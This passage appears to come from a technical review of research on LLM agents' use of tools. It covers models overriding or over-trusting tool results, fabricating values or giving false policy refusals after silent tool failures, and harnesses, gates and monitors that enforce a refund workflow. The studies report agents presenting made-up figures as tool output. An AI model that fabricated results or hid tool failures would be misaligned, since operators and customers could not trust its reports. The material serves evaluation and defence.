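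In a "Tool Ignored" failure, the tool is right, but the model discards its result and gives a wrong answer. A language model classified more than 32,000 cases. In between 40 and 60 percent of the wrong answers, the reasoning contradicted the tool's output, and in over half of these contradictions the tested model followed its reasoning. "Tool Ignored" made up at least 15 percent of the errors for every pairing of four models with four sets of problems.

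That figure is a share of wrong answers, so it leaves out every case where a model overrode faulty code and answered correctly. It can't show whether the models would have scored higher by always trusting the tool. At least one of the prompts also explicitly allowed overrides. The instructions for the SimpleTIR models describe the code's result as "only auxiliary" and let the model choose whether to believe it.

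The proposed remedy, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, decides case by case. It rests on the idea that a model writes code less confidently when the reasoning before it was weak. When the model finishes a block of n tokens, software computes

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where each p is the highest probability the model gave to any token at that position. If C is at least 0.96, the software inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise it inserts one telling the model to reconsider its code or its reasoning.

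Suppose a block has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.60. Then C is 0.94, and the model reconsiders. If the block has forty tokens, with one at 0.60 and the rest at 0.99, C is 0.98, and the model trusts the result. A single doubtful number therefore lowers C less in a longer program, even if the whole answer depends on it.

The method raised average accuracy across five sets of problems by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. It worked about equally well with any threshold from 0.93 to 0.98. Much of the gain for the four 7B models came from one set, Minerva, where they improved by 10 to 17 points. SimpleTIR-7B gained an average of 5 points across all five sets, but only about 2 across the other four. The models still didn't use some correct results after being told to trust them.

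The method would help the refund agent less, because Xu and colleagues measure a model's confidence in code it wrote itself. The shop wrote `validate_refund`, and the agent only supplies the arguments. The model's confidence that it entered the right order number can be high even when the price list behind the tool is a month out of date.

### Ignored results in newer models

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, tested 19 models, some much newer, on 750 finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate tasks that required a tool. Each mock tool returned a value that contradicted what a model would plausibly remember, such as a different share price, so the answer showed whether the model had used the tool's output or its own memory. The table gives the percentage of tasks with each failure.

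| Model | Didn't call the tool | Called it, didn't use the result | Called it, added invented data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 |

Every model except the two Llama models ignored fewer than 6 percent of tool results. Skipping the call was several times as common, so fixing only how models handle results would leave most of the failures in this test uncorrected.

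Models did worst in finance. Excluding the two Llama models, the median model failed a strict check for the tool's exact value in 12 percent of finance tasks and under 1 percent of cybersecurity tasks. Soni suggests that models have stronger priors about share prices and similar figures. The check also fails some faithful paraphrases, so the 12 percent probably overstates how often the model failed to use the result. Because the returned values were deliberately unexpected, the benchmark measures whether an agent follows the tool's output, and an agent that reported the true share price instead would lose marks.

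Two small models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, never made a valid tool call, yet they sometimes introduced plausible figures with "Per" and the name of a tool. A reader who saw only the answer would have no reason to doubt that the model had used the tool. The software that reads the calls may have been partly to blame for mistral-7b's lack of valid calls.

### MemToC

Judging an override requires knowing what the model believed before it saw the result, and whether the model or the tool was right. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues controlled both in *MemToC* (August 2026). They took 542 factual questions with verified answers from an existing dataset and wrote a plausible wrong answer for each. Every model first answered without tools and had to give its best guess. It then received the same question in a new prompt with a tool result, which was the verified answer, the wrong one, an error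 message or nothing.

One question was who played Colonel Sherman T. Potter in the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*. Without a tool, the model correctly answered Harry Morgan. When a tool returned McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer, the model gave that name instead.

This was the usual outcome for the four instruction-tuned models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Model's first answer | Tool result | What the model then did | Share of cases |
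|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | kept its right answer | 6.5–17.1% |
| wrong | right | adopted the tool's answer | 86.0–93.1% |
| wrong | wrong | repeated the tool's answer | 78.4–86.0% |
| either | error message | declined to answer | 73.9–99.5% |

The models followed the tool at almost the same rate whether it was right or wrong. Two annotators read 120 responses in which a model had given the tool's wrong answer, and none of the responses mentioned the disagreement. Since every model had to guess on the first pass, some of its right answers may have been lucky guesses that it had little reason to keep. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, behaved similarly in a single test. It kept 21 percent of its right answers and declined to answer after only 44 percent of errors.

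These findings seem to contradict the "Tool Ignored" study, but the two studies tested different situations. The mathematics models had written long arguments and generated the code themselves, whereas the MemToC models had a short fact and a result that looked like it came from a database. Varlamov and colleagues also found that presentation alone affects whether a model follows a wrong value. Qwen2.5-7B followed the same value 35 percentage points less often when it was presented as a retrieved text passage. A model may have no general tendency to trust or distrust tools, in which case a shop could not look one up.

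*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same deference in small search agents. In one case, a wrong identifier from a search replaced the correct one from the model's memory, and the agent used the wrong one in a later calculation. In other cases, the search found nothing and the agent reported insufficient information, although it could answer correctly without tools. In the refund workflow, reporting insufficient information would be the right response to an empty validation result.

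### Three added instructions

Varlamov and colleagues then tested three instructions, adding one at a time after the tool result. The first warns that tool outputs may be wrong or outdated and asks the model to weigh them against its own knowledge. The second tells the model to trust its own knowledge when it is confident and the tool disagrees. The third tells it to state any discrepancy between the two in one sentence, and to answer "UNKNOWN" if it can't tell which is right. The table gives the results, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B with one version of the prompt.

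| Added instruction | Kept a right answer against a wrong tool | Followed a right tool | Repeated a wrong tool when both were wrong | Declined after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 87.8 | 71.4 | 89.3 |
| Warning | 21.0 | 75.1 | 65.3 | 16.4 |
| Trust confident knowledge | 50.6 | 79.4 | 60.9 | 29.7 |
| State the discrepancy | 12.3 | 23.5 | 18.8 | 89.7 |

The second instruction helped most when the tool was wrong, so its value depends on how often that happens. Applied to the earlier example, these rates imply that the instruction would lower the share of conflicts Llama answers correctly from 76 to 73 percent with a 95 percent accurate tool, and raise it from 20 to 43 percent with the stale tool.

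But the warning also changed what the model did when the tool failed outright. Llama declined to answer after 89 percent of error messages without an added instruction, but after only 16 percent with the warning, probably because it had learned to fall back on memory. Gemma-2-9b was the exception and still declined about 90 percent of the time. A shop that warned its agent about unreliable results could end up with more refunds that no validator had approved.

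The third instruction looks like the worst by accuracy, since Llama followed a correct tool in only 23.5 percent of conflicts, but it is also the closest to what a fixed workflow requires. If most of the remaining cases ended in "UNKNOWN", the shop would lose staff time but no money. The instruction also reduced how often the model repeated a wrong tool result, from 71 percent of cases to 19 percent. It worked less well for Mistral-7B, which declined after errors less often with the instruction than without it.

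Fine-tuning had mixed results too. Two methods helped Llama and Gemma keep more of their right answers when the tool was wrong, without a detectable loss when the tool was right. Neither method did both for Qwen or Mistral. After training with one of them, Mistral kept 42 percentage points more of its right answers but followed the tool 28 points less often when the tool was right, so it had mainly learned to distrust tools.

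### Failures that look like success

The empty result in the last row of the first table raises a separate problem, because the agent first has to notice that something has failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, September 2026) isolated this step with 1,024 requests for exact values in fictional company systems, such as a bank account balance. The harness forced the model to call the tool, and every call, including retries, returned the same unusable result. The model had no way to get the answer, so the only honest response was to report the failure.

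If a tool returns "#Zx!!" as an account balance, a model can respond in four ways. Saying that the service returned an unreadable value is an honest report. Claiming that the model isn't allowed to access balances is an unfaithful refusal, because the tool's description says it can. Passing on "#Zx!!" with a warning that the value may be corrupted counts as hedged. Stating a made-up balance such as $4,182.30, or "#Zx!!" itself without a warning, counts as fabrication. The dishonest rate is the combined rate of fabrications and unfaithful refusals.

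The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, which was prompted to base its answer on the tool's value. The analysis covers the 688 requests that the tool's description clearly allowed, 86 for each type of failure.

| Tool result | Status shown to the model | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
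| Required field missing | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty | ok | 8.1% |
| Cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |

Overall, 14.1 percent of responses were dishonest, all of them after a result marked "ok". The model accurately reported failures that the tool flagged but often missed those it had to infer. For a payment, an honest report of a timeout must also say that the money may have moved. Removing the sentence about relying on the tool's value lowered the rate of dishonest responses only to 10.2 percent.

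The 45 percent fabrication rate for redacted values doesn't separate telling a customer that her balance is "[REDACTED]" from inventing a balance of $4,182.30. She would see at once that something was wrong with the first, but she might act on the second. The judge also came from the same model family as the model under test. The human check covered only 30 responses, though its results matched the judge's in 94 percent of the cases used for the analysis.

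*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested a similar problem with four models, including two frontier ones, and reports that 56.6 percent of valid responses treated empty, null or malformed results as real data. Adding a standard line about protecting privacy and data security raised the share of false policy refusals from 0.25 to 3.95 percent. A customer told that privacy rules prevented the lookup would not learn that the tool was broken, and the shop might not learn it either.

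### Partial data in longer tasks

In Sethi and colleagues' tests, cut-off results were the least dangerous of the undeclared failures, but in longer tasks, partial results were the worst. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected faults into 2,100 runs. The agent asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3 percent of these runs, and in 38.3 percent of those where the tool returned partial data.

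The first study cut off the tool result before the requested value, which made the gap visible, while the second left data that could pass for a complete result. One agent that had to total the revenue in a file received half of the rows and reported $32,000 "across all rows", when the true total was $48,750. In 91 percent of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent called the faulty tool again at most once. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion.

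In these longer tasks, agents sometimes fabricated answers even when a tool declared an error. After a "permission denied" error, they reported failure in 78 percent of runs but still made something up in 15 percent. They had other tools to try, which gave them more chances to build an answer from something else. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated less often than Claude Haiku 4.5 (5.5 percent of runs compared with 19 percent), although the two recovered about equally often.

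Agents have even less to notice when a tool returns a complete, well-formed result with the wrong content. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models such results, for example by moving a number up or down by 20 to 60 percent. The agents treated the result as a problem in 58.8 percent of these trials, compared with 91.3 percent when the tool returned an explicit error. But they also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials with no injected fault, so some of the 58.8 percent was probably coincidence. Models with extended reasoning noticed faults 9 percentage points less often than their counterparts without it. Prompting the agent to check each result made no difference.

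### A named failure state

A more specific instruction worked much better. Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin its answer with the line "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". They instructed it to choose FAILED if the tool had returned an error, an empty or redacted value, unreadable text or data of the wrong shape.

| Change to the prompt | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
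| None | 14.1% |
| Instruction to verify the result, added | 6.5% |
| Instruction to verify the result, replacing the one to rely on it | 4.5% |
| Required status line | 0.9% |

Adding the status line changed 92 responses from dishonest to honest and one from honest to dishonest. Sethi and colleagues attribute the effect to the line giving the model something permissible to say other than an answer. They audited the prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do after a failure. Adding the line to three of them cut dishonest responses by half to four fifths.

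The harness can also read this line. More than 99 percent of the responses marked FAILED were honest, while nearly half of those that omitted the line were fabrications. However, every result in the benchmark was unusable, so these tests can't show how often a model would write FAILED above a good result. The shop would have to measure this before letting the line stop a payment. The line also wouldn't help with a plausible $60, because that result doesn't look like a failure.

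### Checks on the output

The shop can test a result in code before the agent sees it. The useful checks compare the result with different things, and each misses some errors that another would catch.

| Check on `validate_refund` | What it tests | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | the amount is present and is a number | an empty field, "[REDACTED]", "#Zx!!" | any wrong number |
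| Range | the amount lies between $0 and what the customer paid | $60 on a $54 purchase | $48 |
| Freshness | the price record is newer than the last price change | an expired discount | a recent mistake |
| Completeness | the result covers every item in the return | a lamp without its shade | a wrong price for a listed item |
| Cross-check | a second source gives the same figure | $48, or the figure for another order | an error that both sources share |

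A schema check is the simplest option. In the tests by Sethi and colleagues, it could catch every type of undeclared failure except out-of-date values, and the types it could catch account for 84 percent of the dishonest responses. The harness could turn each of these failures into a declared error, which the model almost always reported honestly. Sethi and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. The check is harder to write for text fields because a value like "[REDACTED]" is a valid string. The schema for a flight's status, for example, would have to list the permitted values.

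The wording of an error message may also affect whether a model answers. Varlamov and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer after 89 percent of "service unavailable" messages but only 43 percent of timeout or "permission denied" messages.

Changes like those in Kraishan's experiment would pass any schema check. If one raised the validator's $54 by 20 to 60 percent, the range check would catch it, because the customer paid only $54. If it lowered the figure to between about $22 and $43, only a cross-check against a second source would catch it. That source should be as independent of the first as possible, such as the record of what the customer's card was charged. The agent's own arithmetic is a weaker second source, but a mismatch is still worth flagging.

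An agent can still override a tool's result or invent another after the result has been checked, so the agent's report also has to be compared with the trace. Kaynar and colleagues built two checks that do this. One rejects an answer if none of its main values appears in any tool output. The other recomputes totals, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. The checks were part of a monitor that also used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to supervise the agent's steps. The monitor cut fabricated answers from 17.3 to 10.8 percent of runs and raised correct ones from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. An earlier version, which asked the model to judge whether an answer was fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

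Both checks compare the answer with what the tools returned, so they can't detect that a tool returned too little. The sum of half the rows is $32,000, and the recomputed total would match. A completeness check on the number of rows would have caught that error. The first check is also lenient, because it passes an answer containing invented values if at least one value is genuine. To prevent this, as with AgentLTL's grounding check, the shop would have to require the figure that `validate_refund` returned.

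Operators can't expect the software between a model and its tools to rewrite or annotate a failed tool result before passing it on to the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) surveyed four popular programs for running models and two gateways that route requests to them, and none did this as of October 2026.

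## Enforcing the workflow in code and in training

The shop can give the model clearer instructions to follow the refund workflow, or leave it fewer decisions. The table lists four remedies, starting with the one that leaves the model the most freedom.

| Remedy | What it can guarantee | What it can't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer prompts | nothing | any of the rules |
| Tools that demand proof of the earlier step | no payment without a validation of that order and amount | that the agent validates or pays at all |
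| A harness that checks each call | no forbidden call, even under rules that span several tools | that the agent makes a missing call |
| Code that runs the sequence | that the software requests every call, in order and the right number of times | that the model's judgements are right |

Training can make an agent more likely to follow the workflow, though without a guarantee.

### Clearer prompts

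Rewriting the rules as a program helped some models on SOPBench and made no difference to others. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tried a similar approach on τ²-bench. They had GPT-5.4 turn each domain's policy into a graph of steps and transitions, checked the graphs against the policies, and put each graph in the prompt of a GPT-5.4 agent.

The share of tasks on which all four runs succeeded rose from 46 to 48 percent for airline and from 25 to 32.5 percent for telecom, but fell from 57.5 to 35 percent for retail. On tasks that required changing the database, the graph didn't raise success in any domain. The graph described the procedure accurately, but the agent still had to keep track of which step it was on.

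### Tools that demand proof

The shop could make `validate_refund` return a validation number and have `issue_refund` reject any request without one. The payment service would have to store the order and amount validated with each number and record when an agent uses it. A request for $74 would then fail if the agent had validated only $54. A second request with the same number should return the result of the first, as with an idempotency key.

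τ²-bench contains tools with and without such checks. Many retail tools test their own preconditions, for example that an order is still pending. The airline's cancellation tool cancels any reservation that exists, even if the policy forbids it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78 percent of GPT-4o-mini's failures on the airline tasks left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

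Each of the four added gates is a small function that reads the database before a call executes and rejects the call if it breaks a rule. One gate requires the agent to read a record before changing it. The gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but that experiment was smaller, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

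Nearly all of the gain came from the gate on cancellations. It blocked 161 calls, all of them justified according to the reference solution. In one task, a customer gave false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gate handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without it succeeded in at most one, because the gate checked the booking record instead of relying on the customer's claims.

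The gate on baggage changes blocked 42 calls, but only 2 of them should have been blocked. Reddy and colleagues found that removing any one of the five gates, except the one on cancellations, raised the success rate. Adding gates to the retail tools, which already had built-in checks, lowered success slightly, largely because a bug made the gates reject corrected requests that the tools would have accepted. Even when a gate correctly blocks a call, the agent may not recover. On one airline task, the agent kept triggering the same rejection and failed all five runs.

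### A harness that checks each call

A harness has access to the whole trace, so it can enforce rules that no single tool could check. Winston, Winston and Just built such a harness for the airline domain of τ²-bench in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (March 2026). They translated the rules on tool use into logical constraints. When the agent proposes a call, GPT-4o extracts the facts the rule needs from the conversation, such as when the customer made the booking. The solver Z3 then checks whether the proposed call and those facts can satisfy the policy. If they can't, the harness blocks the call and shows the agent the smallest set of conflicting constraints. The agent can revise its plan up to three times.

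The checker reduced the share of invalid calls among the GPT-4.1 agent's data-changing calls from about half to 29 percent. The agent also made fewer correct changes, so its overall success rate improved only slightly. It became more consistent, though. With the checker, its rate of succeeding in all four runs was 26 percent lower than its single-run success rate, compared with 40 percent lower without the checker.

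The solver always returns the same result for the same facts, but a language model supplies those facts. If GPT-4o extracts the wrong booking date, the solver may permit a forbidden cancellation or block a legitimate one.

Elkoussy and Perez tested what a harness should do after it blocks a call by running the seven models and twelve templates from their benchmark under two forms of enforcement. With block-and-warn, the harness rejects a violating call and explains why, but allows the call if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. With soft-block, the harness ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The table gives the compliance score and the share of correct answers.

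| Model | Compliance: none | Warn | Terminate | Correct: none | Warn | Terminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 0.325 | 0.300 | 0.275 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 0.508 | 0.911 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 0.433 | 0.403 | 0.419 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 0.556 | 0.786 | 0.325 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 0.989 | 0.842 | 0.911 |
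| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 0.944 | 0.711 | 0.644 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 0.828 | 0.767 | 0.597 |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models and lowered it slightly for Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3-Next-80B, which had followed the procedures best without help. Average accuracy rose by about two percentage points, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much; the other five models gave fewer correct answers.

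The conflict is clearest in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose compliance rose from 0.735 to 0.823 with enforcement while its correct answers fell from 94 to 71 percent. The harness probably interrupted a sequence of calls that worked but differed from the reference trace. With warnings, Qwen3.5-397B matched the full sequence more often but chose the right branch less often and made more argument errors. The shop should therefore block only violations that matter to it, since enforcing every detail of a reference trace can make a good agent worse.

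Terminating runs did harm because the agent could no longer recover from a mistake. If an agent keeps making an early mistake, the run ends before the later steps, and all the calls they require are missing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pass rate on the checks on branches fell from 65 percent without enforcement to 21 percent when the harness terminated runs. Elkoussy and Perez write that soft-block was the worst setting for four of the seven models, but their compliance scores show this for three and their accuracy figures for five.

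Agents repeated a blocked call unchanged after only about 2 percent of the warnings, but the experiment counted any other next step as accepting the warning, even a different call that broke the same rule. Block-and-warn also can't guarantee that agents follow a rule, because it lets a repeated call through. The shop could use it for the order of lookups, but preventing a second payment requires a block that the agent can't override.

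### The danger of halting halfway

Ending a run can cause damage that the blocked call would not have caused. Suppose the shop requires its agent to pay the refund, mark the return as closed and then tell the customer. The agent pays, then breaks a minor rule about lookups for the third time, and the harness ends the run. The customer has her money, but the return is still open and nobody has told her. When she asks again, another agent may see an open return and pay a second time.

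Elkoussy and Perez warn about this but could not measure it because their arithmetic tools change nothing. They suggest the right response may be to block, warn, undo earlier steps or call a person, depending on the task. For the shop, the safest place to stop is before the payment. After the payment, the harness should let the agent finish the remaining steps, or pass the case to staff with a record of what has happened.

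### Guidance towards the next step

Blocking a call can leave an agent stuck, because the agent learns only what it may not do. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to book a flight for a customer who asked for business class without the urgent reason that the manual requires. A harness that only blocked calls rejected the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs. In 5 runs, the agent never booked a flight, although an economy ticket was allowed.

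MENTOR, which the researchers behind MANTRA published in October 2026, also suggests a call that would be allowed. It works in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 translates the manual into two sets of rules. One covers the order of calls and the duties the agent must fulfil, and the other covers the permitted arguments.
2. Software turns the first set into a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. It marks a call as unsafe if the call breaks a rule or makes a later breach unavoidable, and as progressing if it helps to fulfil an open duty.
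3. During a run, a small language model converts the request and any free-text tool results into labels that the rules can use.
4. The harness blocks unsafe calls and suggests a permitted one. It also refuses to let the agent end the run while a duty is open.

If the refund agent tried to pay too early, MENTOR would reject the payment and suggest `validate_refund` with the right arguments. If the agent tried to stop after the calculation, MENTOR would tell it that it still had to validate and pay. A harness can do no more than this to enforce a missing call. The agent can still ignore the advice, and in the tests on MANTRA, the harness let the run end after 25 calls.

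With open-weight models, MENTOR can also change the probabilities from which the model picks its next token. It sets the probability of a token that leads only to unsafe calls to zero and adds 0.5 × b to the probability of a token that leads to a progressing call. The counter b starts at 1 and grows each time the agent puts off the progressing call. Suppose a model would choose `issue_refund` with probability 0.7, `validate_refund` with 0.2 and `lookup_order` with 0.1, and that each name begins with a different token. If `issue_refund` is unsafe, `validate_refund` is progressing and b is 1, the new weights are 0, 0.7 and 0.1. After rescaling, the model chooses `validate_refund` with a probability of 87.5 percent, but it could still choose `lookup_order`.

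The next table gives the percentage of MANTRA tasks on which all five runs complied with the manual.

| Domain | GPT-5.4-mini | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Game | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

MANTRA is the researchers' own benchmark, but MENTOR also helped on AgentOrca, an early version of SOPBench. The share of AgentOrca's bank tasks that Llama-3.1-8B passed in all five runs rose from zero to 76 percent.

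MENTOR's guidance explains only part of its advantage over other harnesses. On the operations tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 62 percent of single runs without a harness and in 80 percent with MENTOR. AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules without suggesting a next step, raised success to 71 percent. DynaGuard, which uses a language model to judge each call, lowered it to 34 percent. In one run on the airline tasks, DynaGuard blocked about 50 calls in a row because the agent had not asked for a confirmation that the manual didn't require there. For the larger Qwen3.6-27B, AgentSpec did slightly better than MENTOR on the operations tasks.

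MENTOR is cheap to run. The labelling model cost at most 1.2 cents per MANTRA task, and the researchers translated the manuals with a $100-a-month Claude subscription. But agents made more calls, especially weaker ones that needed several attempts to follow the advice. Changing token probabilities also slowed Llama-3.1-8B from about 0.6 to 2.3 seconds per call on the operations tasks.

MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an agent from telling a customer something false. Anand and colleagues say this makes it unsuitable for work that involves conversations with people.

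Kang and colleagues designed PolicyGuide for such conversations. Before each reply to the customer, a second model compares the conversation with the policy graph and finds the first step the agent hasn't completed. The harness then adds an instruction about that step to the agent's context. Ordinary code stores the agent's position in the graph, so neither model has to track it.

They also prove that even a perfect checker can guarantee that an agent follows a procedure only if the checker runs before every action where the agent could first depart from the procedure. A checker that runs only before database changes doesn't meet this condition. In telecom support, for example, an agent may tell the customer to restart the phone before diagnosing the fault, and the checker can't block this instruction because it isn't a tool call.

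The telecom results fit this argument. Without guidance, the GPT-5.4 agent succeeded in all four runs on 19 percent of tasks. A checker that ran only before changes raised this to 20 percent, and PolicyGuide raised it to 61 percent. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, the agent reached 67.5 percent with the graph and 35 percent when the second model worked from the original policy text. In retail, where the policy has fewer ordered steps, PolicyGuide's gain on the full set of tasks was less than two percentage points and not statistically significant.

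Kang and colleagues also checked the order of steps on the smaller telecom set. With PolicyGuide, 56 percent of runs solved the task and followed every applicable step, compared with 17.5 percent without it. The second model costs about $0.40 per conversation. PolicyGuide blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that immediately retries can make the change.

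### Code that runs the sequence

The shop can remove most of these problems by writing the refund workflow as an ordinary program. The program looks up the order and asks the model which item the customer wants to return and whether her complaint qualifies. It then calculates the refund, validates it and requests the payment with a key. Finally, it puts the validated figure into a message the model drafted.

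The program can't skip the validator, look up the order twice or report the calculator's figure in place of the validator's. It can also keep the case open after a timeout, because the run no longer ends when the model's output does. But if the model picks the desk lamp when the customer meant the floor lamp, the program will refund the wrong item, and the trace will still satisfy every rule about calls.

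The programmer also has to anticipate what customers will do. If a customer adds a lampshade to her return after validation, the program must go back and validate the new total. Each such case needs code, while an agent might work out the right step from the prompt. Enforcing the workflow in code suits a refund with four fixed steps better than telecom support, where the next step depends on what the customer finds on her phone.

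FlowAgent, which Kang and colleagues compared with PolicyGuide, enforces only part of the workflow in code. Its code checks whether earlier calls have happened and prevents duplicates, but the model still chooses each step. It solved 35 percent of the 40 telecom tasks in all four runs, compared with 25 percent for the agent alone. This result is weak evidence of how well a program that ran the whole sequence would work, because such a program would leave the model far fewer chances to deviate.

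### Training on the compliance score

Elkoussy and Perez also used their compliance score as a training reward for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The reward for a run was

R = 0.5 C + 0.25 A + 0.25 e^(−d),

where C is the compliance score and d is the distance from the reference trace. A missing or extra call adds 1 to d, and a call to the right tool with the wrong arguments adds 0.5. A is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for any other answer.

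A compliant refund would earn 1.00. With the shop's checks from earlier, an agent that skips the validator but reports $54 would earn about 0.60, because C is 0.51, A is 1 and d is 1. An agent that pays the refund twice would earn 0.77, the same as one that does a second lookup, so the shop would have to change the weights before training on this reward.

The training set had 300 short tasks built from 15 patterns, each needing at most eight calls. The model attempted each task 16 times, and training made it more likely to repeat the attempts that scored above the average of those 16. The whole run took 317 hours on one desktop machine.

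| Test tasks | Compliance, before and after | Correct answers, before and after | Average calls, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns with new numbers | 0.56, 0.85 | 5%, 67% | 5.1, 5.0 |
| Two patterns left out of training | 0.63, 0.80 | 8%, 46% | 6.3, 5.8 |
| Trained patterns with new tool names | 0.65, 0.77 | 23%, 62% | 5.2, 5.7 |
| Full benchmark | 0.56, 0.78 | 13%, 57% | 50.5, 9.1 |

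The gains on unfamiliar patterns and tool names suggest that the model learned something general about following procedures. On the full benchmark, the untrained model cycled through the tools without making progress. Training cut the average number of calls from about 50 to 9, but some tasks in the benchmark need up to 50, so the trained model may stop too soon on the longest ones.

The model never correctly answered the template with the hardest control flow, before or after training. This template puts one loop inside another and chooses a tool according to each result. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the reward gives no useful signal when the model can't produce even part of the right trace.

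On a simpler nested-loop pattern that was in the training set, correct answers fell from six of seven to one of seven after training. Elkoussy and Perez argue that the untrained model had passed with short traces that skipped the loop. That is hard to reconcile with the untrained model's compliance score of 0.956, because missing calls should have failed several checks. With only seven tasks, the cause remains unclear.

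The experiment covers one small model and one training run. It shows that compliance can serve as a reward, but a trained model still chooses its own calls. If even one double payment is unacceptable, the shop also needs code that blocks a second payment.

### When an output format blocks the tools

Enforcing one rule can make another impossible to follow. Software that reads an agent's report often needs it in a fixed format, such as JSON. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) investigated an agent that stopped calling tools when its operators enforced such a format.

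In one study, researchers tested six open-weight models and GPT-5.4-mini on tasks that required a search for outside information. With tools alone, every model called them in every session. When the researchers also enforced a JSON format, the open-weight models made no calls, while GPT-5.4-mini called tools every time. Simplifying the format made no difference, nor did a setting that is supposed to force a tool call.

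The cause was in the software that runs the models. To guarantee valid JSON, it gives every token that would break the format a probability of zero. In the case that Li, Zhang and Lv traced, a tool call began with an angle bracket, which the format didn't allow at any point. The model therefore couldn't write a call, however high a probability it gave the bracket. Further training didn't help, because the software applies the restriction after the model has calculated its probabilities.

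Some of the resulting reports looked complete. One model filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results", and others marked a search as needed but didn't run one. In the shop, an agent under the same restriction could return a neatly formatted refund report without calling the validator.

Li and colleagues fixed the problem by splitting the work into two steps. The model first calls its tools without any format restriction. The harness then turns the tools off, adds their results to the context and asks for the report in JSON. In their tests, this restored tool calls in every session and kept every report valid, but it required an extra model request. OpenAI's strict mode for arguments is different because it applies inside a tool call and doesn't prevent the model from starting one.

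### Errors in turning a manual into rules

A harness enforces the rules in its code, which may differ from those in the written policy. Winston and colleagues needed four attempts to translate a 1,242-word airline policy into logical code. Simply asking a language model for the code produced syntax errors and undefined terms. Feeding the errors back produced code that ran but left out many rules. A specialised Amazon service produced about 600 lines, which covered around 95 percent of the policy according to a model judge.

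Those 600 lines still permitted forbidden calls. One rule allowed a customer to cancel within 24 hours of booking, but nothing in the code forbade other cancellations. A solver doesn't infer that restriction from context, as people usually do. In the shop, the rule "if the agent has validated the refund, it may pay" has the same fault, because it doesn't forbid paying without validation. The rule has to be coded as "the agent may pay only if it has validated the refund".

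Winston and colleagues wrote the final version with custom instructions and manual corrections. They found some of the loose rules by running the benchmark and fixing what went wrong, so their results may be better than they would be on new tasks.

MENTOR's results also depend heavily on which model writes the rules. Qwen3-8B passed all three runs on 64 percent of the operations tasks with rules written by Claude Opus 5, but on only 34 percent with rules from a Claude Sonnet model. Errors in the labels lowered the pass rate even more. In the game domain, the agent passed all three runs on 80 percent of tasks when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, but on only 2 to 7 percent with any of five open-weight models not trained for the job. Without a harness, it had passed all five runs on at least a third of the tasks. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on GPT-4.1's labels raised the rate to 68 percent.

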